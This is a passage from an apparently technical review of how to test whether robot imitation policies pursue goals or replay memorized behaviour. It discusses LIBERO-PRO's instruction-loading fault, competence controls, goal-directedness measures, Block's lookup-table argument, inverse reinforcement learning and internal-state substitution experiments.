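LIBERO-PRO's tests with reworded instructions and new tasks store the new instruction in a task file, but the released code read the instruction from the file's name, which still had the original wording. Chen and colleagues explain that the policy therefore received the old instruction while the simulator checked whether it had done the new task. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the fault.

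Suppose a test changes the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, but a fault means the robot still receives the original instruction. A robot that followed instructions perfectly would pick up the soup and score zero, and so would one that ignored its instructions and repeated its training. If the test only rewords the instruction, the same fault means the robot receives only the familiar wording, so it passes even if it could not have understood any other.

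*RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) compares the published scores of $\pi_{0.5}$ with a re-evaluation from a discussion thread about the benchmark's code. The table adds the scores Chen and colleagues measured after correcting the fault.

| Success of $\pi_{0.5}$ on new tasks | Published | Re-evaluation with the new instruction | Chen and colleagues, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1% | 53% | 53.0% |
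| Object | 1% | 10% | 11.0% |
| Goal | 0% | 22% | 21.2% |
| Long | 1% | 18% | 17.0% |

The two corrected sets agree closely. In the re-evaluation, $\pi_{0.5}$ also averaged 4% when the instructions came from the file names, so the fault probably explains its published scores. Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which instruction each published entry had received. The zeros that Zhou and colleagues report for OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ on new tasks are therefore weak evidence until someone reruns those models. The failure of $\pi_{0.5}$ is real, since it still completes only about a quarter of the new tasks after the correction.

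The published scores for reworded instructions are also suspect, although $\pi_{0.5}$ still reached 96% in the re-evaluation when it received the new wording. The fault does not affect tests that move objects or change their appearance, because those tests keep the same instruction. When Singh and Kanjilal reran the Object swaps, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 19.5% of runs, close to the published 17%. On the Spatial swaps, Chen and colleagues measured 46.6%, compared with a published 20%, and the fault cannot explain that difference.

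*Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) still uses the uncorrected scores. It lists $\pi_{0.5}$ at 1% or 2% on the new tasks of every suite, and its own policy at 31% to 58%. With the corrected scores, its policy's lead shrinks from 57 percentage points to 5 on Spatial, and from 46 to 36 on Object.

Zhou and colleagues also replaced an instruction with nonsense such as "xxx" and found that the arm still put the salad dressing in the basket. They conclude that the model ignores the content of its instructions. They do not explain how they gave the model the nonsense text. If they wrote it into the task file and used the released code, the model would have received the original instruction. The result is still plausible for some models, since OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well on the Object suite without any instruction.

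Test code can also introduce unintended changes. *La-JEPA* (2026) reports that the LIBERO-Plus evaluator appended technical settings to the instruction in 8,493 of its 10,030 test variants. In one variant meant to change only the camera angle, the instruction ended "in the basket view 0 0 100 2 4 initstate 0". With clean instructions, one policy built on a video generator gained 19.3 points. Policies built on vision-language models, such as $\pi_{0.5}$, changed by at most 1.4 points, so the stray text cannot explain much of their failure.

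Chen and colleagues checked their corrected test with a scripted program. The program found the target's name in the instruction that the policy would receive, looked up the object's true position in the simulator, and carried out a standard pick-and-place movement. On the new tasks of the Object suite, it succeeded in 90 of 100 runs, while $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 11%. Given the old instruction, the program would have fetched the old object and failed, so its success shows that the new instruction arrived. Its success also shows that the arm could do most of the tasks, but not that $\pi_{0.5}$ could recognize the objects or grasp them where they stood, because the program read positions directly from the simulator.

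### When the learner cannot do what the test requires

A competence control checks whether the required action was possible. Running the scripted program checks whether the task can be done. To check whether the learner has the skill, the tester has to use a setting that requires the same skill but makes the goal easy to choose.

Some tests include tasks that cannot be done. Singh and Kanjilal examined the files LIBERO-PRO uses to move the target by increasing distances, and found that 0.1 in the benchmark's unexplained units equals 7 cm. At the largest displacement, 35 cm, half of the 200 runs along each axis were impossible because the target was out of the arm's reach, the basket was off the table, or the file would not load.

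These errors do not fully account for $\pi_{0.5}$'s failures, because it also failed every run that was possible at that distance. RageVLA is a second reference, a policy that Singh and Kanjilal trained by imitation on demonstrations with objects scattered across the table. Unlike the script, it has to find the objects with its cameras. It succeeded in 83% of the possible runs along one axis and 52% along the other. But it learned from different data, so its success does not show what $\pi_{0.5}$ was able to do.

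Zhou and colleagues built a partial control into their new tasks by using only objects and actions from the training set. A policy has therefore handled each object before, though perhaps never in its current location.

Recording both where the arm went and whether it finished the task helps to separate poor skill from a wrong target. On the Spatial suite of LIBERO-CF, Fang and colleagues found that $\pi_0$ touched the object named in the instruction in 70.9% of runs but completed the task in only 34.4%. In more than a third of runs, it reached the right object and then failed. With only the completion rate, these runs would look like failures to follow the instruction.

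### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turn the competence control into a number. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use its abilities for a given goal, and measure it as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\max_{\pi' \in \Pi_c} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

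Here $R_\pi$ is the system's score on the task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the score of an agent that acts at random, and $\Pi_c$ is the set of policies with the same relevant abilities as the system. The measure is 1 if the system does as well as its abilities allow, so a system with weak abilities can still reach 1. It is 0 if the system does only as well as chance. A negative value means the system does worse than chance, which suggests that it consistently tends towards something else.

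The maximum in the denominator is the difficult part to estimate. Everitt and colleagues do it by splitting a task into parts and testing each part separately. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, whose heights it could measure only imprecisely. The researchers first asked the model just to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks it believed to be tallest.

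With four blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose that the simulated agent averages 16.8 cm and the model itself averages 16.2 cm. Then

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{16.2 - 15}{16.8 - 15} \approx 0.67$$

so the model achieves two thirds of the improvement over chance that its measuring ability would allow.

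In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all since superseded, and found that most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something than when it only had to estimate a height. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its towers but did not get it to use its abilities fully.

The measure assumes that the system understands how the parts of the task fit together. If it doesn't, poor planning will look like a lack of goal-directedness. The parts must also require less goal-directedness than the whole task, or the measure will underestimate the system's ability. The measure covers only the goal the tester has in mind, so an imitator that always walked efficiently to the top right corner would score badly if that goal were reaching the cup and perfectly if it were reaching the corner.

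The same idea applies to a robot on tasks that don't involve building towers. A tester could measure how often a policy picks up the tomato sauce when it is the only object on the table, in the same position as in the test. If the policy succeeds 60% of the time with the sauce alone and 11% with the other objects present, and random movement never succeeds, its score is about 0.18. If it succeeds only 12% of the time with the sauce alone, its score is about 0.92, and the same 11% reflects poor skill at picking up the sauce.

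### When something familiar gets in the way

A learner may be able to pursue a goal in some circumstances and lose it in others. Fang and colleagues found higher success rates after they removed the familiar object from LIBERO-CF scenes, which suggests that the object can make a learner lose the goal.

A robot's own earlier movements can also cause a failure. In *RoboThink* (2026), a robot began one task and then received the correct instruction for another. After the robot had executed three short sequences of movements for the wrong task, its policy completed the corrected task in only 7% of runs. When the robot first retraced its movements and then started again, the rate rose to 91%. The policy could follow the new instruction from a familiar starting position but usually failed when it was partway through another task.

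A planner with the right goal would find a way from wherever the arm happened to be, so a policy that has to return to the start probably relies on routines that begin there. These failures do not show that the instruction has no effect, though a tester who never tried the same request from the usual starting position might conclude that from a low success rate.

The control is to remove the suspected obstacle and repeat the test without making the task easier in other ways. If the suspected obstacle is an object, this means comparing the effect of removing it with the effect of removing an irrelevant object. If it is a bad starting position, this means resetting the arm while keeping the scene and the instruction the same.

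### When the demonstrations fit more than one goal

Even a learner that infers goals perfectly can fail if the demonstrations do not settle which goal is right. On the three-by-three grid, the cup always stood in the top right square and the demonstrator always moved right, right, up, up. Suppose an inverse planner considers two goals, "the cup" and "the top right", and gives each a prior probability of one half. Both goals lie in the same square, so the demonstrated moves have the same likelihood $L$ under either, and

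$$P(\text{cup} \mid \text{moves}) = \frac{0.5\,L}{0.5\,L + 0.5\,L} = 0.5$$

With $n$ demonstrations, $L$ becomes $L^n$ and still cancels, so a thousand demonstrations leave the planner exactly where it began.

The tester now moves the cup to the top left. If the planner chooses a goal at random in proportion to its beliefs, it goes to the old place half the time. If it acts on the more likely goal and its prior favours places even slightly, say 0.51 to 0.49, it goes to the old place every time. The tester would record a complete failure, although the planner drew the correct conclusion from its evidence.

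One demonstration with the cup in a different place can break the tie. Suppose the cup stands in the top left, and the demonstrator goes up, up and stops there. The two moves are weak evidence on their own, because they could also be the start of a shortest path to the top right. Stopping is much stronger evidence. If a demonstrator ends at its goal 95% of the time and at the other candidate square 5% of the time, then

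$$P(\text{cup} \mid \text{stops at top left}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = 0.95$$

A second demonstration of this kind raises the probability to 0.997.

Adding the one new demonstration to a hundred old ones gives the same 0.95, because the old ones fit both goals equally well. In behaviour cloning, however, the new demonstration is only one of 101 examples, and a policy that ignored it would still predict the other hundred perfectly. If an imitator still goes to the corner after this training, ambiguous evidence no longer explains the failure. The imitator has either failed to infer the goal or given too little weight to the one demonstration that distinguishes the two goals.

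Moving the cup resolves only one ambiguity. If the cup is always the only object on the grid, the demonstrations fit both "go to the cup" and "go to whatever object is there", so the tester also needs demonstrations in which the demonstrator passes a ball on the way to the cup. The tester can check whether the demonstrations distinguish the possible goals by running an exact inverse planner on them, but only if the planner's list of candidate goals includes the alternatives. The planner for the Baby Intuitions Benchmark did not have these alternatives in its list.

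Ambiguous demonstrations are a weaker explanation for failure in robots that follow instructions. If the word "cup" always went with the top right during fine-tuning, the demonstrations alone don't show whether it means an object or a place. But vision-language-action models start from networks whose training data usually included cups in many places. A policy that treats the word as the name of a location has failed to use what its original network could have learned from that data.

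### Failures that count against goal inference

A failed test is good evidence that the learner has not inferred the goal if the change appeared in the learner's input, the demonstrations or instruction made the goal unambiguous, and the learner was capable of the required behavior. What the learner did instead also matters. A robot that reaches for the right can and drops it probably lacks skill, while one that neatly puts the wrong can in the basket has the skill to move cans. It might still be unable to tell the two cans apart, so the tester has to check that separately. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's competent run past the coin showed that it could navigate the level, but its training had never distinguished the coin from the end of the level.

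The table applies these checks to some of the failures found so far.

| Failure | Main alternative explanation | Evidence against pursuit of the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Near-zero published scores of $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO-PRO's new tasks | The policy probably received the old instruction | Very weak |
| Chess network plays Horde badly as Black | The position does not reveal the new objective | Very weak |
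| Simple cloning network expects the agent to return to its old place in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (26.3%) | The familiarization trials also fit a preference for the place | Weak |
| GR00T-N1.7 moves without a coherent pattern in over a quarter of the changed Goal runs | The policy may lack the skill or not recognize the situation | Weak |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ keeps to its original movement towards the plate in all 30 Spatial runs that name another destination | It may not know how to reach the new destination, but it does not try | Fairly strong |
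| $\pi_{0.5}$ keeps its original behaviour in 25 of 30 runs after the target and another object trade places | It may fail to recognize the target in a new place, though it usually follows a 10 cm shift | Strong |

The last two failures are evidence against the claim that the stated goal controls what $\pi_{0.5}$ does in those scenes. They are weaker evidence that the network has no information about the goal, because in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* the same model reached the moved object more than twice as often when one internal route from the instruction was blocked. To show that a learner cannot infer goals at all, a tester would need a learner that passes the competence controls but still fails across many layouts, after demonstrations varied enough for an exact inverse planner to identify the goal.

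## What a passed test shows

Suppose a tester moves the cup in 20 episodes and the imitator goes to it in 17 of them. The less often other kinds of learner would produce the same result, the more strongly it supports the view that the imitator pursues the cup.

Say that a learner pursuing the cup would reach it in 90% of such episodes, allowing for some slips, and that a learner replaying memorized moves would reach it in 10%, because the cup sometimes lands at the end of its old path. If the episodes are independent, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

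$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{goal})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{replay})} = \frac{0.9^{17} \times 0.1^{3}}{0.1^{17} \times 0.9^{3}} = 9^{14} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{13}$$

Replay is out of the running. But suppose the cup was usually the nearest object, so that a learner heading for whatever is nearest would reach it in 80% of episodes. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{goal})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{rule of thumb})} = \left(\frac{0.9}{0.8}\right)^{17} \left(\frac{0.1}{0.2}\right)^{3} \approx 0.93$$

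and the same 17 successes count very slightly against the goal account.

| Rival account | Success rate it predicts | Ratio in favour of the goal account |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of memorized moves | 10% | 23 trillion |
| Random choice between two objects | 50% | 175 |
| Going to the nearest object | 80% | 0.93 |

A test is therefore decisive only against rivals whose predictions the tester has worked out. If the goal account is true, it would take about 80 episodes of the same kind, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the nearest-object rule. If the tester instead puts a ball closer to the start than the cup is, so that the rule predicts a 10% success rate, two successes in two episodes give odds of 81 to 1.

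The predicted rates have to be set independently of the result. A tester who can choose the rival's rate afterwards can always pick 85% to make it fit. It is safer to write the rule of thumb as a short program, such as one that captures whenever it safely can in Horde, then run it in the same scenes and count its successes. Grachev and colleagues ran a program built from stored demonstrations on the standard LIBERO tests, and it did so well that a high score there is only weak evidence against copying.

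The calculation also treats the 20 episodes as independent, but repeated runs in one scene are not. If the tester ran each of five scenes four times, and the learner nearly always did the same thing within a scene, the test provides only about five independent pieces of evidence. Success in four of the five scenes gives a ratio of $9^3$, or 729, against replay, which is still strong evidence but far less than a ratio in the trillions.

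### A table that holds every answer

No behavioural test can completely rule out memorization, because a large enough lookup table could pass it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Block described a machine that converses this way. Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed within an hour in which one side replies sensibly. After each remark from a judge, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. It can answer anything the judge might type, yet Block holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

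In the three-by-three grid, the learner can stand in any of nine squares and the cup in any of the other eight, so a table covering every situation needs only 72 entries. A planner could fill in the best move for each, and a learner using the table would then reach the cup wherever the tester put it. A tester could never distinguish this learner from the planner by watching their moves. The same holds for any larger test with a finite number of situations.

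Block considers the objection that his machine could not exist. He roughly estimates that an hour of conversation allows $10^{1500}$ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, which one conceivable counterexample can refute. But someone testing an imitation learner is examining an actual network, so only rival mechanisms that could physically fit inside it matter.

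Physical limits give some reason to doubt that a machine could pass a long conversational test by memorization alone. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Shieber calculates how long a conversation such a machine could sustain, given how much information a region of space can hold and how fast signals can cross it. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he puts the limit at a few seconds.

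A similar estimate works for robots. If ten different objects can sit in any of 100 spots on a table, and the instruction can name any one of the objects, there are about $6 \times 10^{20}$ situations. The largest chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained has 270 million parameters, which at 32 bits each come to fewer than $10^{10}$ bits. A network of that size could not store one bit for each situation, let alone a movement. If the tester draws 20 situations at random after training has ended, a lookup table that covered even half of all situations would have about one chance in a million of holding the answers to all 20.

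If a network cannot store every answer, that rules out a complete lookup table but little else. The network must use some rule that covers many situations, but the rule can be as simple as "go to the nearest object," which takes almost no memory. Block suggests that a hybrid machine, with relatively few stored conversations and a bag of tricks, might converse as well as most people do. The robot policies that choose a familiar routine and then track whatever is at the end of it are hybrids of this kind.

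An imitator is also more restricted than Block's machine, whose programmers could write an answer to anything. The imitator's entries come from demonstrations and from whatever data its network learned from earlier. Suppose the demonstrators cover 40 of the 72 grid situations and the tester uses the other 32. A plain record of the demonstrations has no entry for those 32. A record that uses the most similar entry instead will still get some right, so the tester should favour withheld situations whose closest demonstrated neighbour calls for a different move.

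Success on such combinations is evidence that the learner did more than memorize, but the additional ability may be modest. The robot that Yang and colleagues trained with CRAFT could have handled colour pairings it had not been shown by joining two learned steps, such as picking up the yellow cube and putting a cube on the green plate. It would not have needed to work out a route or compare possible futures.

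### Describing a system as an agent or as a device

Testers need not name their rivals one at a time. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two whole families of explanation. A device, in their terms, is a mapping from inputs to outputs. An agent is a system that one describes by the function it optimizes. They average over many devices to get $M_d$, the probability that a device would have produced the observed behaviour, and over many agents to get $M_g$. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

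$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts to its last move and to what is directly ahead, which may be a wall, an empty square or a balloon of some colour. This gives 24 possible contexts, and any move can be assigned to each. An agent takes the best available moves towards one of the four balloons, but makes errors at some unknown rate.

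Suppose a system takes ten steps to the right along a straight corridor and reaches the only balloon in that direction. The device family initially treats every move from an empty square as equally likely, so it gives the first step a probability of 1/4. The probabilities of the later steps rise to 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on, and the product over ten steps is 1/286. The agent family gives probability 1/4 to that balloon being the goal and, averaged over every possible error rate, 1/11 to ten correct moves in a row, for a product of 1/44. The run is therefore 6.5 times as likely under the agent description. If the two descriptions were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is now 0.87.

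The table gives Orseau and colleagues' results for longer runs. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a lower score means a higher probability. The 6.85-point gap for the run straight to a balloon means that run is about 940 times as likely under the agent description.

| What the system did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
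| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Changed balloons partway, scored with one fixed goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| The same run, scored with goals that may change | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

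The two rows for the run that changed balloons use the same movements. Their verdicts differ because the researchers allowed agents to change their minds, so the verdict depends on which agents and devices are compared. The devices here could sense only one square ahead. A device that could sense its position on the grid could reproduce the straight run after one demonstration, and would be a much better stand-in for an imitator that has memorized a route.

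A verdict of "agent" also does not imply that the system plans. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo, which responds directly to the board without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. A chess network that imitates Stockfish would very likely get the same verdict for the same reason. The method tests whether a goal is a good summary of what the system does, not whether the system represents that goal.

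### Which goal the behaviour fits

A tester who accepts that the learner pursues some goal still has to work out which one. Inverse reinforcement learning provides exact results on how much a tester can infer about a goal from behaviour.

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterized every reward function that would make a given policy optimal in a given environment. In the notation of Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a policy $\pi$ is optimal for the rewards $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

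$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0$$

$R$ lists the reward for each state. $P_\pi$ gives the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and $P_a$ gives them for always taking action $a$. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the expected total of these discounted rewards from each state under the policy. The condition requires that taking a different action once, then following the policy again, never increases this total.

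Suppose a mouse in a row of three squares always moves right and stays in the last square once it gets there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for the left, middle and right squares satisfy the condition. The total discounted future rewards from those squares are 8.1, 9 and 10, so moving right is always best. Rewards of 0.8, 0 and 1 give totals of 8.9, 9 and 10, so moving right is still best. A mouse with the first set of rewards has no interest in the left square, while a mouse with the second likes it almost as much as the right one. They behave identically in this environment, so watching them for longer would not show which mouse has which rewards.

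Closing off the right square with a wall can distinguish the two mice, because the one that likes the left square will go there and the other has no reason to. Gambles can then measure how much the first mouse likes the left square. The tester offers a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the right square with probability $p$ and the middle square otherwise. If the mouse's reward for the left square is 0.8, it takes the gamble only when $p$ exceeds 0.8. Each offer can halve the range of possible values, so ten offers can narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

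Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible in a logarithmic number of experiments. This requires that the states and actions stay fixed and that the experimenter can choose any rules for how actions lead from one state to another. If the experimenter must choose from a limited list of environments, repeatedly picking the one expected to give the most information is close to the best strategy.

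Two kinds of ambiguity remain after any number of experiments. First, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change behaviour. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are therefore equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and Amin and Singh treat the difference as a matter of units. Second, a constant reward, such as zero everywhere, fits any behaviour.

An agent that makes mistakes can be more informative than a perfect one, because how often it makes each mistake shows how much the alternatives differ in value. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies roughly this kind of agent, with an objective that also favours some randomness in its choices. It shows that observing such an agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, is enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

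These results give testers of imitators a mathematical reason to vary the scene. Twenty successes in one layout may be consistent with many goals, and a few well-chosen layouts can narrow them down. But the results assume that the system optimizes something. If a planner filled in every entry of Block's table, Amin and Singh's method would return the planner's reward, so finding a reward does not show that a learner inferred a goal. The method is more useful when no reward except a constant one fits the learner's behaviour across all the layouts, because this shows that the learner does not optimally pursue any single goal defined over those states. A real imitator makes occasional mistakes, so the tester would need a version of the check that tolerates errors.

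### Changing what the actions do

The tests so far change the goal, the scene or the instruction. A test could also change the effects of the learner's own actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, with ice underfoot. The mouse ends up on the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

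$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse goes where it intends only a quarter of the time. The cheese has not moved, but choosing left now gives the 0.70. A mouse that knows about the ice and wants the cheese should set off away from it.

Making the ice worse can distinguish between explanations of the mouse's behaviour that moving the cheese cannot. A mouse with the rule "head towards the cheese" passes every test that only moves the cheese. It fails on the worse ice because the rule contains nothing about the consequences of each step.

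Kenton and colleagues use the same idea to criticize the comparison of agents and devices. A method that looks only at what a system does may count a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because it stops the water perfectly. Testing with a wider pipe would reveal the mistake, since the rock would not change size to fit. The paper also points out that when a system has only a couple of possible behaviours, describing its goal cannot be shorter than stating what it did.

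The definition is awkward for imitators because, as Kenton and colleagues note, most learned policies stop changing when training ends. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so by their definition the thermostat alone is not an agent. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built it differently. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

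Retraining an imitator as part of the test does not help much in telling whether it has inferred a goal or memorized actions. Suppose the tester changes the effects of the controls, collects new demonstrations and retrains the imitator on them. The demonstrator adapts to the new controls, so the recordings change, and the imitator changes with them. A lookup table filled from the new recordings would change too. The adaptation may therefore come entirely from the demonstrator, and we would expect to see it in either kind of imitator.

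A useful version of the test must leave the demonstrations unchanged and give the trained imitator a way to detect the change. On the three-by-three grid, a tester could swap two commands, so that "up" moves the learner right and "right" moves it up. The cup must not be in the top right, because the demonstrated commands would still reach it by the other edge. With the cup in the top left, "up" would move the learner right, away from the cup. If its input includes its earlier commands and their results, a learner that chooses commands by their consequences could detect the swap and correct for it. A learner that sees only its current position could not detect the swap, so its failure would be as uninformative as the chess network's poor play in Horde.

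Kenton and colleagues caution that what such experiments identify depends on which variables the modeller included. Their procedure labels some variables as decisions and others as the objectives those decisions serve. If the true objective is missing from the model, the procedure instead labels the variables that directly cause it as the objective. For example, if the model included which square the learner reached but not whether the cup was there, the procedure would label reaching the square as the learner's objective.

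### Whether there is a fact to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go much further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing from difficulties like this one that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement indicates only how well a chosen formal model fits a system.

Much of their argument concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may want the cheese now or want to claim it for later. Someone can always add another condition to the description of a goal and ask whether the mouse wanted that too. They also consider a maze with no cheese, where every route is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering looks the same as the best possible search.

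They argue that searching inside the system does not avoid the problem, because different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than Rajcic and Søgaard draw from it. Sorting points into two classes is a poor proxy for pursuing a goal, and it is hard to tell what a network has learned from its raw weights. The two tasks used data with different distributions, so testing each network on points from both tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned. The result is a reason to prefer studying behaviour and internal activity over raw weights, though Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the limits of their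 classifier may explain it.

The argument about fineness is harder to answer, and part of it is right, because a finite set of tests cannot separate all the goals that someone could write down. But a tester can ask whether the imitator pursues the cup or the nearest object, and those two goals predict different behaviour in a scene with a ball beside the start. The answer is relative to those two candidates, as the likelihood ratios were earlier, but two testers who disagree about what goals are would still count the same successes. If two descriptions of a goal would never lead to different behaviour in any environment, Amin and Singh's treatment suggests that there was nothing to tell apart. By that standard, the maze without cheese is a badly chosen test, and putting cheese in it would fix the problem.

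Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, offer a measure that is openly relative in this way. One version compares two ways in which a policy $\pi_0$ might have arisen:

$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{draw a reward at random, then find a near-optimal policy})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{draw a policy at random})}$$

A classifier was trained to estimate the ratio in small random worlds with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether the policy chose to stay where it was, which goal-directed policies did less often. The measure depends on the two ways of drawing policies, but anyone who uses the same two gets the same number. As is usual for such measures, an imitator that has copied a planner's every move in one environment gets the planner's score there, because the two have the same policy.

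Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating such measures as practical tools, provided that users state their assumptions. They propose running simulations and observing how behaviour unfolds under varying constraints. Tests of imitators already do something similar by moving goals and blocking paths.

### Replacing the internal state

If behaviour alone cannot exclude every rival explanation, the next step is to examine the system's internals. Chen and colleagues gave $\pi_{0.5}$ the internal state from another task, which sent the arm closer to that task's object in 109 of 200 runs and in none of the controls.

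Chen and colleagues found the same thing in GR00T-N1.7, which has a different internal design. The arm ended nearer the other object in 121 of 200 runs with a replaced state, and in none of the control runs. With both models, the robot completed its original task in all 200 control runs and in none of the runs with a replaced state.

The 200 runs cover 50 pairs of tasks with four runs each, and the four runs usually agreed, so they are not 200 independent results. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the arm ended nearer the other object in all four runs for 25 pairs and in none for 21. Still, in all 50 pairs the arm shifted further towards the other object than it did in the matching controls, so there is little doubt that the state affects where the arm goes.

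The experiment shows that the state carries a task code, meaning information about which task to do that the policy acts on, but not that the code is a goal the policy plans towards. The arm would move towards the tomato sauce whether the code was a label that triggers a stored routine for fetching it or a representation of the sauce as the thing to reach. The replacement state also contained visual information from the other task's opening scene, where the object was in its usual place, so the arm may have been heading for that place.

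Replacing the state and changing the layout together could distinguish the two readings, because only a policy that plans should then reach a moved object or get around a new obstacle. Chen and colleagues did not vary the layout in this experiment. The robot completed none of the substituted tasks, but this is not evidence against planning, because the replacement state did not update as the arm moved.

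Instruction-dependent codes also appeared in a check on recorded frames from the real robot arm, which suggests that they are common. Chen and colleagues swapped either the part of the state that came from the instruction or the part that came from the images. Swapping the instruction's part redirected the predicted movement in about three quarters of 48 pairs, and swapping the images' part did so in about one fifth. This held for a conventionally trained policy and for two policies trained on demonstrations in several layouts, although the conventionally trained one had succeeded far less often at new positions. Finding such a code in a network therefore does not predict whether the robot will reach an object that has moved.
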